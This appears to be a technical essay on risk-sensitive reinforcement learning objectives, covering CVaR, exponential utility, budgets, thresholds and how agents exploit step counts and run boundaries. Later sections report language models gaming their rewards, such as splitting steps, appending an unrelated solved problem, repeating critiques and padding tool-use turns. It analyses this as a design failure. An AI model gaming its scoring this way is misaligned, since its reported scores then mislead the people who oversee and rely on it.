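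The theorem covers undiscounted sums over runs of a known length, so it doesn't apply to the minimum or the product over steps. It also requires the measure to change only a little when the results change a little on average. The worst possible result fails this condition, because a disaster with a tiny probability changes it completely, but backward planning does optimise it. Keeping a full distribution of results for each state, as distributional reinforcement learning does, doesn't let an agent optimise any more measures exactly by backward planning.

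Kupper and Schachermayer reached a similar conclusion in 2009 from the theory of risk measures. They showed that a dynamic risk measure must be entropic if it is consistent over time, depends only on the probabilities of the results, and counts every possible loss. The entropic family includes the mean and the worst case as limits. Their proof assumes that new randomness can enter at every step.

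Nested CVaR isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't depend only on the probabilities of the final outcomes. In the prize example, two steps, each with a 5 per cent hazard, leave a 9.75 per cent chance of getting nothing, and nested CVaR is 0.25. If a single draw decides the result with the same probabilities, nested CVaR is 0.025.

### Why exponential utility works

The exponential turns a sum into a product:

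$$e^{-\beta(r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots)} = e^{-\beta r_0} \times e^{-\beta r_1} \times e^{-\beta r_2} \times \dots$$

As with any product of positive scores, the past factors don't affect which continuation is best, so the agent needs no memory of them. It minimises the average of the product, and taking logarithms gives an equation much like Bellman's:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta V(s')} \Big\}.$$

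In the example with state X, the ranking is now the same at both times:

| Caution | Certain 5, at the start | Gamble, at the start | Certain 5, in X | Gamble, in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.23 | **1.25** | 5 | **5.29** |
| $\beta = 1$ | **0.686** | 0.684 | **5** | 4.69 |

In exchange, the agent can't become bolder when it is ahead or more careful when it is behind, even if the designer wants it to. The right $\beta$ also depends on the units of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on choices as doubling $\beta$. The measure is also sensitive to errors in the predicted distribution. Marthe and colleagues' bound on how far such an error can shift it grows exponentially with the range of possible totals, while the corresponding bound for CVaR depends only on the level.

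### Discounting changes the policy over time

With discounting, the scores from step $t$ onward enter the total as $\gamma^t(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots)$. The exponent then contains $\beta\gamma^t$ where it contained $\beta$, so the agent's effective caution shrinks at every step and it ends up close to maximising the mean. (Marthe and colleagues print the factor as $\gamma^{-h}$, which has the right direction only if $h$ counts steps back from the end.)

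The best action in a state can therefore depend on when the agent gets there. In state X, the certain 5 is better if caution is above about 0.68. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, caution is 0.73 at step 3 and 0.66 at step 4, so an agent that reaches X by step 3 should take the 5 and one that arrives later should gamble. The agent stays consistent if it tracks the step number. If it resets its caution to 1 in every state, it will always take the 5, which departs from its plan when it reaches X after step 3.

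Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, avoid the need for a clock with an equation that Porteus proposed in 1975:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\theta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\theta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}.$$

The agent applies the same level of caution, $\theta$, to the next state's value at every step. The equation has exactly one solution, and the agent's best policy depends only on the current state.

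An agent that learns from experience can't estimate the logarithm of an average from a single transition, so the first of the paper's two algorithms keeps a separate estimate of the average, which it updates faster than the values. The second works with the exponentials directly and needs only one estimate. Thoppe and colleagues prove that both converge when there are finitely many states and actions. They also show that the first algorithm's error after $n$ updates can shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if a simulator supplies independent samples. They prove a comparable rate for the second algorithm only for a simplified version with a single number.

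In their example, a safe action always scores 0, while a risky one scores 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of trapping the agent in a state that scores −10 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk because the risky action is worth 0.917 and the safe one 0.826. Under the new equation with $\theta = 0.1$, the risky action is worth −47.59 and the safe one 0.

Thoppe and colleagues also claim that the solution equals the exponential utility of the discounted total, but this fails when outcomes after the next step are random. Suppose two steps score nothing and the third scores 10 or 0 with equal probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\theta = 0.9$, the exponential utility of the discounted total is 0.69, while the recursive equation gives 0.62. The two objectives can also lead to different behaviour. In the trap example, the agent using the recursive equation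 never takes the risk, whereas one maximising the exponential utility of the discounted total would start taking it after about 40 steps, when its caution had faded.

### Is changing the plan irrational?

Iancu and colleagues report that theorists regard inconsistent preferences as a typical sign of irrational behaviour. At the start, the agent in the first example would pay a broker 0.3 to remove the gamble from X, since 1.67 − 0.3 is more than 1.33. If it then reached X, it would pay 0.9 to get the gamble back, since 6 − 0.9 is more than 5. Its inconsistent preferences would leave it with the gamble it began with and 1.2 less money.

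This argument applies to the fixed agent, but the precommitted agent would refuse the second payment. The objection to precommitment is that zeros that can no longer occur lead the agent in X to turn down an option it would prefer if it evaluated its position afresh.

The strength of that objection depends on whose results the tail describes. If a company sends out 1,000 robots, about 500 end with 0 and about 500 reach X. Those zeros are real results for the company, and the average of its worst 750 results is higher if the robots in X take the 5. If a person faces the situation only once and reaches X, she has no zeros elsewhere to count, and it is much harder to explain why her next choice should depend on an outcome she has already avoided.

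There is also a practical case against nesting. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) cites work arguing that nested measures are hard to elicit and justify, and that they don't match what decision makers mean by risk. On this view, a measure of the final result is easier to specify and interpret. For example, a ferry company could explain a limit on the worst 1 per cent of its years more easily than a limit on the worst 1 per cent of days, with each day valued by the worst 1 per cent of the days that follow. Managers told Iancu and colleagues that nested assessments felt "overly conservative", although the theorem on nesting shows that they aren't always.

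Haskell and colleagues say there is no established way to choose between these approaches. Precommitment is the natural choice for a designer with a norm about the whole distribution of runs, because it is the only one of the three versions that optimizes for that distribution. Nesting suits an agent that must be able to justify each decision from its present position, but the designer should check the CVaR of the resulting policy, since the nested value is a different quantity.

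### The plan approved and the plan carried out

A safety review can be invalid if the agent doesn't keep to the plan that was reviewed. If an inspector approves the fixed agent's plan because of its CVaR of 1.67, the agent that goes into service will replan and have a CVaR of 1.33, even if the inspector assessed the plan correctly and the environment behaves as predicted. Testing the plan as written would not reveal the difference, so the inspector has to run the agent with replanning switched on and measure the results.

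The agent's forecasts have the same fault. Suppose it could take a guaranteed 1.5 instead of starting the run. The fixed agent declines because it expects 1.67, but it gets 1.33. An agent that foresaw its own change of mind would accept the 1.5. Haskell and colleagues mention work on investment that takes this approach, treating the choices over time as a game and looking for an equilibrium.

An agent that foresees its later choices also has a reason to restrict them. It would give up as much as 0.33 at the start to make the gamble unavailable in X, or to prevent itself from replanning there. The restriction helps if the agent's model of the environment is right. But if the agent finds in X that the gamble actually gives 9 or 10, the restriction keeps it from taking an option that is better by any measure. A precommitted policy that stores a target is more flexible, because the agent can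 respond to new facts while still judging its options by the original standard.

The agent must keep the target or the adjusted level in memory for the whole run. If an operator restarts the precommitted agent in X and it loads the original level of 3/4, it becomes a fixed agent and takes the gamble.

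## Thresholds, budgets and counts of lapses

A precommitted CVaR agent carries a calculated target through its run, whereas people who set rules for conduct usually choose the number themselves, such as three speeding offences a month or ten sales a week. Four different rules are called thresholds, and they permit very different conduct.

### Four rules with one name

Let $h_t$ be the harm done at step $t$, a number that is never negative.

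| Rule | Condition | Norm it can state |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse limit | $N_c \le k$ in every run | At most $k$ lapses; with $k = 0$, never fall below a standard |
| Total cap | $\sum_t h_t \le d$ in every run | At most $k$ lapses, with each lapse weighted by its severity |
| Average cap | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t h_t] \le d$ | Rarely end in catastrophe, if a run's harm is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise |
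| Target probability | $\Pr(\sum_t r_t \ge z)$ as high as possible, or at least $p$ | Rarely end in catastrophe, if missing the target is the catastrophe |

Engineers call the version with a minimum probability $p$ a chance constraint.

A limit on the number of lapses doesn't account for how bad each one is. Under a limit of three offences, a driver who exceeds the speed limit three times by 80 km/h passes, while one who exceeds it 20 times by 2 km/h fails. A cap of 60 km/h on total excess speed reverses both results, because the first driver's total is 240 km/h and the second's is 40 km/h.

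If every offence counts as one unit of harm, the lapse limit and the total cap are the same rule. The other two rules are looser, as four driving policies show. Each run lasts one month, the limit is three offences, and the chance constraint requires at least 90 per cent of months to stay within that limit.

| Offences per month | Average | Total cap of 3 | Average cap of 3 | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
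| 3 in every month | 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0 in 95% of months, 60 in the rest | 3 | fail | pass | pass |
| 0 in 60% of months, 7 in the rest | 2.8 | fail | pass | fail |
| 3 in 95% of months, 100 in the rest | 7.85 | fail | fail | pass |

The average cap of 3 offences a month allows some months with 60, because months with none offset them. At most 5 per cent of months can have 60 offences, but one month in a thousand could have 3,000 if all the others had none.

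### Keeping a count or a budget

A penalty on the fourth lapse alone can enforce a limit of three, as with the speeding offences earlier, if the state includes the number of lapses so far. The count needs only five values: 0, 1, 2, 3 and "over".

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do the same for a total cap by adding the remaining budget $z$ to the state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - h_t}{\gamma_h},$$

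where $\gamma_h$ is the discount factor for harm. With no discounting, a budget of 3 and harms of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 leave budgets of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0. With discounting, an unspent budget grows. At $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an agent that causes no harm for 110 steps can then afford nine lapses instead of three, because the rule treats late harm as less important. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_h$ to 1 for their own method in all their experiments.

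Sootla and colleagues train agents to minimise a task cost within a budget. Once the budget falls below zero, their method replaces the task cost with a large fixed number $n$ at every remaining step. If $n$ were infinite, any policy with a finite expected cost would have to stay within the budget with probability one. They prove that the Bellman equation holds for every finite $n$, and that the optimal values rise towards those of the infinite case as $n$ grows. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore handle the budget unmodified.

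A cap that must hold on every run can be impossible to meet. Every route open to the ferry company carries some risk of sinking, so no policy avoids all sinkings with probability one. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is too restrictive for some applications.

### Putting a price on average harm

A Markov decision process with a cap on average harm is called a constrained Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate's ConSat rule, which maximises one quantity subject to a floor on another, has the same form. The agent needs no memory of past harm, because both the expected score and the expected harm are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Linear programming can therefore find the best policy in polynomial time.

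Learning agents usually use a Lagrange multiplier, a price $\lambda$ on each unit of harm:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t h_t\Big] - d\Big).$$

Training raises the penalty on harm while average harm is above the cap and lowers it while average harm is below. Suppose a driver has ten chances to speed each month, each worth 1 to her, and the cap is an average of three offences a month. If the penalty per offence is below 1 she always speeds, and if it is above 1 she never does, just as with a fixed penalty. At exactly 1 she is indifferent, and she can meet the cap exactly only by speeding at some chances and not at others. She could speed with probability 0.3 at each chance, or speed at every chance in 30 per cent of months and never in the others. Both policies average three offences a month, but the first exceeds three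 in 35 per cent of months and the second in 30 per cent. Both score the same under the objective as speeding exactly three times every month.

Sootla and colleagues compared their budget method with two methods for average caps. One adds a Lagrange multiplier to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and the other, CPO, builds the cap into each update. In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, every test run of the budget agents stayed within a budget of 30, while some runs of the average-cap agents exceeded it.

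The difference was clearer with a double pendulum and a budget of 40, where doing the task well meant causing more harm. The average-cap agents learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the cap on average, but harm varied widely between runs, and some runs resembled those of an agent trained with no cap. The environment was deterministic, so random changes in it during a run did not cause the unsafe runs.

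The budget method did less well in a navigation task with dozens of sensor readings. A few runs exceeded the budget, and a few others did so badly at the task that they pulled down the method's average. The average-cap agents had a better average but regularly exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues used five training seeds and 100 test runs in most experiments. Even 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6 per cent, so the claim of safety "with probability one" rests on the theory. The budget method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

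*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) later extended the approach to exploration during training, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extended it to endless runs judged by average reward.

### How hard it is to hit a target

To maximise the probability of reaching a target, an agent adds its running total to the state and scores 1 at the end if the total reaches the target. In *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, Koenig, Muise and Sanner describe deadlines and fuel limits this way, using a function of the total that jumps from 0 to 1. Applying the function to each step instead would change the objective. If a lunar rover has 10 units of energy and plans three trips that use 4 units each, every trip is within the limit, but together they need 12 units.

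The running total can take a great many values, which makes the problem hard in general. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a target with at least a given probability. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof assumes a known process with finitely many states, actions and possible scores, and a fixed number of steps. The result holds whether or not the policy may use memory or randomness.

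The proof turns a packing puzzle into a decision process. The puzzle is to choose items with total value at least $V$ and total weight at most $W$. At each step the agent packs or skips an item. Packing an item of weight $w$ earns its value, but the run continues safely only with probability $2^{-w}$, and a failure brings a penalty larger than the total value of all the items. Suppose the items have values 6, 5 and 4 and weights 3, 2 and 2, with $V = 9$ and $W = 4$. Packing the last two earns 9 with probability $2^{-4} = 1/16$. Any other selection worth at least 9 succeeds with probability 1/32 or less. A policy can therefore reach 9 with probability at least 1/16 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

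*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives sharper results for the related question of whether some policy keeps its total cost within stated limits with at least a given probability. In its model, each move has a non-negative integer cost, and every policy eventually reaches a final state with probability one. The limits can be a single upper bound or a combination, such as "at most 10, or between 15 and 20".

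| Process | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No choices and no loops | PP-complete |
| No choices, loops allowed | Solvable in polynomial memory; exact difficulty unknown |
| Choices but no loops | PSPACE-complete, even with one upper limit |
| Choices and loops | EXP-complete for combinations of limits; unsettled for one upper limit |

A PP problem is to decide whether at least half of a vast number of outcomes have some property, and PP includes every problem in NP. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. EXP-complete problems are the only ones in the table that provably need more than polynomial time. By contrast, an algorithm can minimise the expected cost in polynomial time.

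These results depend on writing large numbers compactly. A budget of a million can be written in 20 binary digits, but the running total can take about a million values. Haase and Kiefer point out that the time is polynomial in the budget itself, so problems with small budgets are easy. For whole-number scores between $-K$ and $K$, Xu and Mannor's method needs about $2TK|S|$ states for runs of $T$ steps. With 100 states, 100 steps and scores of up to 10, that is 200,000 states, which an ordinary computer can handle. Scores of up to a million would require 20 billion.

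A planner can round fractional scores down to a fine grid. Xu and Mannor show that this method finds, in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, a policy that reaches the target $V$ at least as often as any other policy reaches $V + \varepsilon$. The margin matters when totals cluster at the target. If the best policy always totals exactly $V$, it never reaches $V + \varepsilon$, so the guaranteed probability can be zero. Koenig and colleagues instead approximate each state's value with a piecewise linear function of the running total. A planner can bound the error with one such function above the true values and another below.

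Under a chance constraint, the best policy may need to randomise. Suppose an agent wants the highest mean return it can get while keeping its return above zero in at least half its runs. In a two-step example from Defourny and colleagues, the best deterministic policy has a mean of 1.12 and a return above zero in 52 per cent of runs. A policy that randomises in one state raises the mean to 1.32, with a return above zero in exactly 50 per cent of runs. As with CVaR, the agent can't find that policy by choosing in each state separately. Enforcing the constraint separately in every state gives a mean of 1.29 with randomisation and 0.92 without. Xu and Mannor solve the problem by adding the running total to the state and treating the share of runs that meet the threshold as an average to be constrained, which linear programming can handle.

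### Using up the allowance

Under a limit of three offences a month, three count the same as none. If speeding saves any time, the driver's best plan includes three offences a month, and she will choose the occasions when exceeding the speed limit by a large amount saves the most time.

Sootla and colleagues' experiments give indirect evidence that learning agents tend to use up the harm they are allowed. When they removed the remaining budget from the double-pendulum agent's state, the agent caused much less harm but did much worse at the task. They suggest that an agent that can't see its budget leaves part of it unused as a precaution. The agent that could see its budget used more of it, which was the better policy under the rule. A designer should therefore set the cap at a level of harm that would be acceptable in every run, because a capable agent has a reason to reach it.

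### Stopping when the target is met or lost

Suppose a salesperson needs ten sales this month and can make at most two a day. With two days left, she has a reason to work only if she has made between six and nine sales, because with fewer she can't reach ten and with more she already has.

*The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* (Chung and Narayandas, 2016) found people behaving this way at a Swedish chain of 94 electronics shops. The chain paid a commission that jumped at several levels of average sales per hour. Until April 2015 it calculated the average monthly. In May it switched most salespeople to a daily average, with the same levels and rates, and kept 26 people in five shops on the monthly one for comparison. The daily quota raised sales mainly among low performers, who had been giving up late in the month when they were too far behind.

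Sales per hour rose by 10 per cent in the shops that switched, from \$149.06 to \$163.96, and by 9 per cent in the comparison shops. The raw averages therefore suggest a small overall effect. The evidence that salespeople gave up comes from how different salespeople responded at different times of the month.

The budget method of Sootla and colleagues has the same weakness. After the budget runs out, every action incurs the same penalty $n$, and no later action can restore the budget. An agent that exceeds the budget by accident therefore has no reason to limit further harm, just as an agent scored by its minimum has no reason to improve after a terrible step.

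Thresholds tied to a date also give people a reason to shift work across it. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Oyer (1998) studied sales at manufacturing firms, whose managers and salespeople often have pay that jumps at annual targets. After accounting for ordinary seasonal changes, sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the start than in the middle. Salespeople who are just short of a target can persuade customers to buy early, and those who have passed it can hold orders back for the next year. Salespeople can also work harder near the deadline, which could produce the same pattern. The pattern therefore supports a response to the fiscal year but doesn't show how much of that response was wasteful.

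### Gambling when behind

Suppose an agent has 8 points, needs at least 10 and has one step left. It can take 1 point for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 3 points. The certain point would leave it with 9, which is too few, so the gamble is better even though its average gain is only 0.3 points. The gamble would still be better if it lost 1,000 points the other nine times in ten, because the rule counts every total below 10 as the same failure.

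Haase and Kiefer give an example in which an agent must keep its total cost at 5 or below. The first move costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. For the second move, the agent chooses between a certain cost of 3 and an equal chance of 1 or 6.

| Cost so far | Chance of success, certain 3 | Chance of success, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | **0.5** |

The best policy plays safe when it is ahead and gambles when it is behind. It succeeds 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always making the same choice. Xu and Mannor give an example with the same two probabilities. Both examples are calculations of the best policy, so they show what behaviour the objective rewards, but not whether a particular trained agent will learn it.

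Whether this risk-taking is a fault depends on whether some failures are worse than others. A traveller who is about to miss a flight loses little by trying a risky short cut if every late arrival is equally useless. But for a courier robot that is running late, crashing on the short cut is much worse than delivering the parcel an hour late. The designer then needs a separate limit on crashes, because the delivery target gives the robot no reason to avoid them once it is behind.

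### The case for thresholds

Some goals depend on meeting a target. Xu and Mannor give the example of a drive to the airport, where the average journey time matters less than the chance of catching the plane. They also cite research concluding that people tend to think of risk mainly as failing to reach a goal. An objective with a target can express such a goal directly, while a penalty per minute can only approximate it.

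Lapse limits and total caps are also easy to state and check. A driver can remember "no more than three offences", and an inspector can check it from one month's record. A penalty weight of 1.7 per offence would mean little to either. Checking a probability threshold takes many runs. An inspector needs 59 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a policy succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. A cap on the average can take even longer to check, because the driver who goes on rare sprees has a 60 per cent chance of showing no offences in ten monthly records.

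A threshold can leave room for work that the score doesn't measure. *Bonuses versus commissions*, a field study at one firm, found that a bonus for reaching a quota produced lower short-term revenue and more manipulation of sales timing than a commission on every sale. But salespeople neglected unrewarded tasks more under the commission. The study attributes this to the fact that people who have met a quota no longer sacrifice those tasks for extra sales. Losing the incentive to sell more can therefore lead to shirking or to other useful work.

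The corresponding argument for artificial agents is that a threshold limits the reward for extreme optimisation. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Suppose a courier robot can choose among 1,001 delivery plans. One exploits a fault in the inspector's form and scores 50. The others don't exploit it and score between 0 and 1, and 200 of them score at least 0.8. An agent that maximises the score always picks the plan that exploits the fault. An agent that picks at random from the plans scoring at least 0.8 has a 1 in 201 chance of picking it.

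The protection comes from the random choice, which a threshold alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose the honest plans reach 0.8 with a probability of at most 0.97, and the faulty plan always reaches it. An agent that maximises the probability of reaching 0.8 will again pick the faulty plan. It will also keep working to raise that probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent. To satisfice, the agent must stop once the probability is high enough, and the designer must specify how it chooses among the plans that pass. The designer must also set a threshold that honest plans can reach, because at 1.1 only the faulty plan passes.

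### Smooth penalties

A designer can replace the jump at a threshold with a slope. For the lapse limit, the simplest version subtracts a fixed penalty for every offence after the third. If each offence is worth 1 to the driver and the penalty is 10, her best plan still includes exactly three offences. After an accidental fourth, she still has a reason to avoid a fifth. But a large enough gain can again outweigh the penalty, so she would commit an extra offence that was worth 12 to her.

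When an agent has a target to reach, the designer can penalise the shortfall. The table uses the earlier example of an agent with 8 points, a target of 10 and one step left. The logistic curve, $1/(1 + e^{-(x-10)})$ for a final total of $x$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the target. In the hidden-target case, the target is equally likely to be 9, 10, 11 or 12.

| Objective | Sure 1 | 10% chance of 3 |
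|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching 10 | 0 | **0.1** |
| Minus the average shortfall below 10 | **−1** | −1.8 |
| Average of the logistic curve | **0.27** | 0.18 |
| Probability of reaching the hidden target | **0.25** | 0.075 |

All three alternatives remove this gamble, but only the shortfall penalty removes such gambles in general. Suppose the agent has 5 points and can take a sure 1 or a 20 per cent chance of 4. The sure point has the smaller average shortfall, 4 against 4.2. But the gamble scores higher on the logistic curve, 0.06 against 0.02, because the curve bends upwards below the target, so risk raises the average score there. Reducing the curve's width makes it steeper and closer to the original jump. If the width shrinks from 1 to below about 0.46, the agent with 8 points gambles too.

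The shortfall penalty still gives the agent no reason to continue past 10. A small reward for every further point would give it one, but would also bring back some of the incentive for extreme optimisation that the threshold removed.

### Rolling windows

A limit of three offences per calendar month lets a driver commit three on 31 January and three more on 1 February. A limit of three in any 30 consecutive days prevents this, and the driver regains allowance only as each old offence expires. She can still commit about 36 offences a year by using the whole allowance.

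A rolling limit takes more memory to track than a monthly one. If there is at most one offence a day, an agent with a monthly limit has to remember the date and a count from 0 to 3, which gives 120 combinations in a 30-day month. With a rolling limit, it has to remember the dates of up to three offences in the past 29 days, which gives 4,090 combinations.

Another remedy is to shorten the window, which the Swedish experiment tested. The daily quota gave weaker salespeople a fresh start each morning, but Chung and Narayandas found that some high performers gave up during the day if it began slowly, whereas a late sale would still have counted toward a monthly quota. Salespeople also sold more cheap items, and even the best sold fewer high-margin products, which reduced the firm's profits. The value of returns fell slightly relative to sales in the shops that switched and rose slightly in the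 others, although management had feared that daily quotas would lead staff to push unwanted goods on customers.

### Undisclosed limits

In the table, hiding the target stopped the agent with 8 points from gambling. Hiding it works like a smooth penalty, because when the agent doesn't know the threshold, its probability of passing rises gradually with its total. This approach also shares the logistic curve's weakness. An agent with 5 points gambles, because a sure gain of 1 can't reach any of the four possible targets, while a gain of 4, which has a 20 per cent chance, would reach the lowest.

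An agent that trains over many runs will soon find a fixed hidden limit. If the limit is one of 1,024 whole numbers and the agent can choose its total, ten pass-or-fail results are enough. The designer can prevent this by drawing a new limit for each run, but the penalty averaged over runs is then smooth, and the designer could have published it instead.

Keeping the limit secret also removes the rule's main practical advantage, because a driver can't plan to obey a limit she doesn't know or tell whether an inspector has applied it fairly. Hiding the inspection dates instead avoids this problem. The driver still knows the rule, but she can't save her good behaviour for inspection days.

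## Exploits through step boundaries, run length and scoring noise

A driver can exploit a monthly limit because the boundary between runs is an arbitrary calendar date. The boundaries between steps are often just as arbitrary. When a courier robot collects a parcel and carries it to a door, an inspector could count that as one step or two. An agent that can influence the count can raise its combined score without behaving any better.

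### Merging, splitting and duplicating steps

Suppose the robot collects the parcel well, which deserves a score of 0.9, and carries it badly, which deserves 0.3. If the robot presents both as one step, the inspector gives that step 0.6. The table shows how this and two other moves change the combined score, with the agent's gains in bold.

| Operator | Merge 0.9 and 0.3 into one 0.6 | Split a 0.6 into two steps of 0.6 | Repeat the 0.9 in a run of 0.9 and 0.3 |
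|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 → 0.6 | **0.6 → 1.2** | **1.2 → 2.1** |
| Mean | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.6 | **0.6 → 0.7** |
| Minimum | **0.3 → 0.6** | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Product | **0.27 → 0.6** | 0.6 → 0.36 | 0.27 → 0.24 |
| Geometric mean | **0.52 → 0.6** | 0.6 → 0.6 | **0.52 → 0.62** |
| Lapses below 0.5 | **1 → 0** | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Merging helps under the minimum, the product and the lapse count because the good part of the merged step hides the bad part. None of these three moves helps under the maximum, but splitting a step into unequal parts does. If the robot presents a step worth 0.6 as two steps worth 0.9 and 0.3, its maximum rises to 0.9.

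Merging can also reduce the number of lapses counted when every part of the step is bad. A driver who speeds past three cameras without slowing down could claim she committed one offence, so a limit of three would still allow her two more.

The effect of merging depends on how the inspector scores the merged step. If she gave it the score of its worst part, 0.3, merging wouldn't help under the minimum or the lapse count. Step boundaries don't affect the result if the inspector combines the parts of a step by the same rule used to combine the steps. The merged step would then score 1.2 under the sum, 0.3 under the minimum, 0.9 under the maximum and 0.27 under the product. Under the mean it would score 0.6 and count as two steps. But people and learned scorers usually give a step one overall rating, which needn't follow any of these rules.

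A designer can also fix the boundaries in advance, with one score per parcel or per minute. The agent then can't merge or split steps, but it can still repeat easy work.

### Models that learned to change the step count

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B under four reward formulas. All four used a scorer that marks each step right or wrong and then judges the whole solution. They measured accuracy separately, on three sets of mathematics problems with known answers. The last column of the table gives the exploit that appeared when a safeguard was missing.

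| Reward formula | Average accuracy (%) | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 41.1 | Adding an unrelated problem |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of steps marked right | Lowest of the four | Splitting steps |
| Verdict, credited only to steps whose marks agree with it | **44.0** | Splitting steps |
| 80% verdict, 20% step marks divided by the number of steps | 41.2 | Merging all steps into one |

Under the second formula, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with simple additions spread over several steps. With one wrong step, going from 18 correct steps out of 19 to 38 out of 39 raises the reward by only 0.011. But the training algorithm compares the rewards of 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences by their spread. When all 16 get the same verdict, a tiny difference in the share of correct steps can decide which solutions the model learns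 from.

The fourth formula had the opposite effect. In a solution with ten correct steps, each step's mark is worth 0.1, so the last step gets little credit, while a solution written as a single step gets the full 1.0 throughout. The scorer still tried to divide such a solution into several steps, but it typically marked the first one correct, so the model kept getting credit.

The first formula needed a check that each solution contained exactly one answer and nothing after it. Without the check, the model attempted the assigned problem and then added a different problem that it could already solve. These solutions scored a perfect 1.0 while true accuracy fell almost to zero. With the two scorers that grade individual solution steps, this happened within 50 to 100 training steps.

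The accuracy figures are weak evidence for ranking the formulas. Two of the three test sets have 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer on either raises the average by 1.1 points, and the top formula leads by less than three points. The evidence on step counts is stronger, because the model changed the count in the direction that each formula rewarded.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and first rewarded it for recall, the share of a human critic's points that the model also made. Extra critiques can't lower recall, so the model wrote far too many. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises points the human didn't make, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. The reward for the critiques rose while the reward for the outcome fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check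 for repetition first.

Few experiments so far train the same agent under several operators and measure true quality separately. Cheng and colleagues compared the sum with the minimum, and Fan and colleagues compared the mean with the minimum. Rahman and colleagues changed more than the operator and didn't test a minimum, a product or a tail measure. Other researchers compare operators on finished answers. *VersaPRM* (2025), for example, computes the minimum, the mean and the last score from the same set of step scores. These comparisons show which operator picks good answers, but a model that never trains on an operator can't learn to exploit it.

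### Stopping early, padding and starting again

An agent can also raise its score by changing how long it runs. Extra steps can't raise a minimum or lower a maximum, so a minimum favours stopping early and a maximum favours carrying on. A product also favours stopping early if scores are below 1. Under a mean, the agent should stop if the remaining steps would score below its average so far.

The sum favours long runs if scores are positive and short ones if they are negative. Suppose the robot scores −0.1 for each step, a delivery takes 20 steps and adds 0.5, and a crash subtracts 1 and ends the run. Delivering the parcel totals −1.5, while crashing at the first step totals −1.1. Adding 0.2 to every step score would remove the reason to crash but reward the robot for taking a long route. The same change would never affect which run has the higher minimum or maximum score.

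*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model that padded its runs while editing videos with software tools. Its reward combined a score for the finished result with scores for good conduct at each turn, such as inspecting the footage. After update 30, the conduct score kept rising while the result score fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before producing a final edit. Lowering the weight on conduct to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The model then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, little better than the 0.559 for a model trained on results alone.

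If the agent can decide when a run ends, it can also put its bad steps in separate runs. Suppose a robot's first delivery scores 0.3 and its next seven score 0.9. The table shows the average result per run if the robot counts all eight deliveries as one run, starts a new run after the bad delivery, or counts each delivery as its own run.

| Operator | One run | Two runs | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
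| Sum | **6.6** | 3.3 | 0.825 |
| Mean | **0.825** | 0.6 | **0.825** |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.825** |
| Maximum | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.825 |
| Product | 0.143 | 0.389 | **0.825** |
| Share of runs without a lapse | 0 | 0.5 | **0.875** |

If each run contains only one delivery, the first five operators all reduce to the average score. An agent that can restart at will can therefore avoid nearly all the effect of a minimum or a product.

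Restarting affects limits on risk too. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of a lapse, and the designer wants at least 90 per cent of runs to have none. Only 37 per cent of 100-step runs have no lapse, but if the agent splits the same work into ten-step runs, 90.4 per cent have none. If a run scores 1 without a lapse and 0 with one, the 10 per cent CVaR is 0 for 100-step runs and 0.9 for single-step runs.

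The agent gains even more if the designer leaves unfinished runs out of the average, because it can then abandon any run that starts badly. This helps under every operator. Spreading work over several agents has a similar effect. Ten robots with a limit of three lapses each can commit 30 lapses in total, and a company that judges itself by its best robot can raise its score by adding robots.

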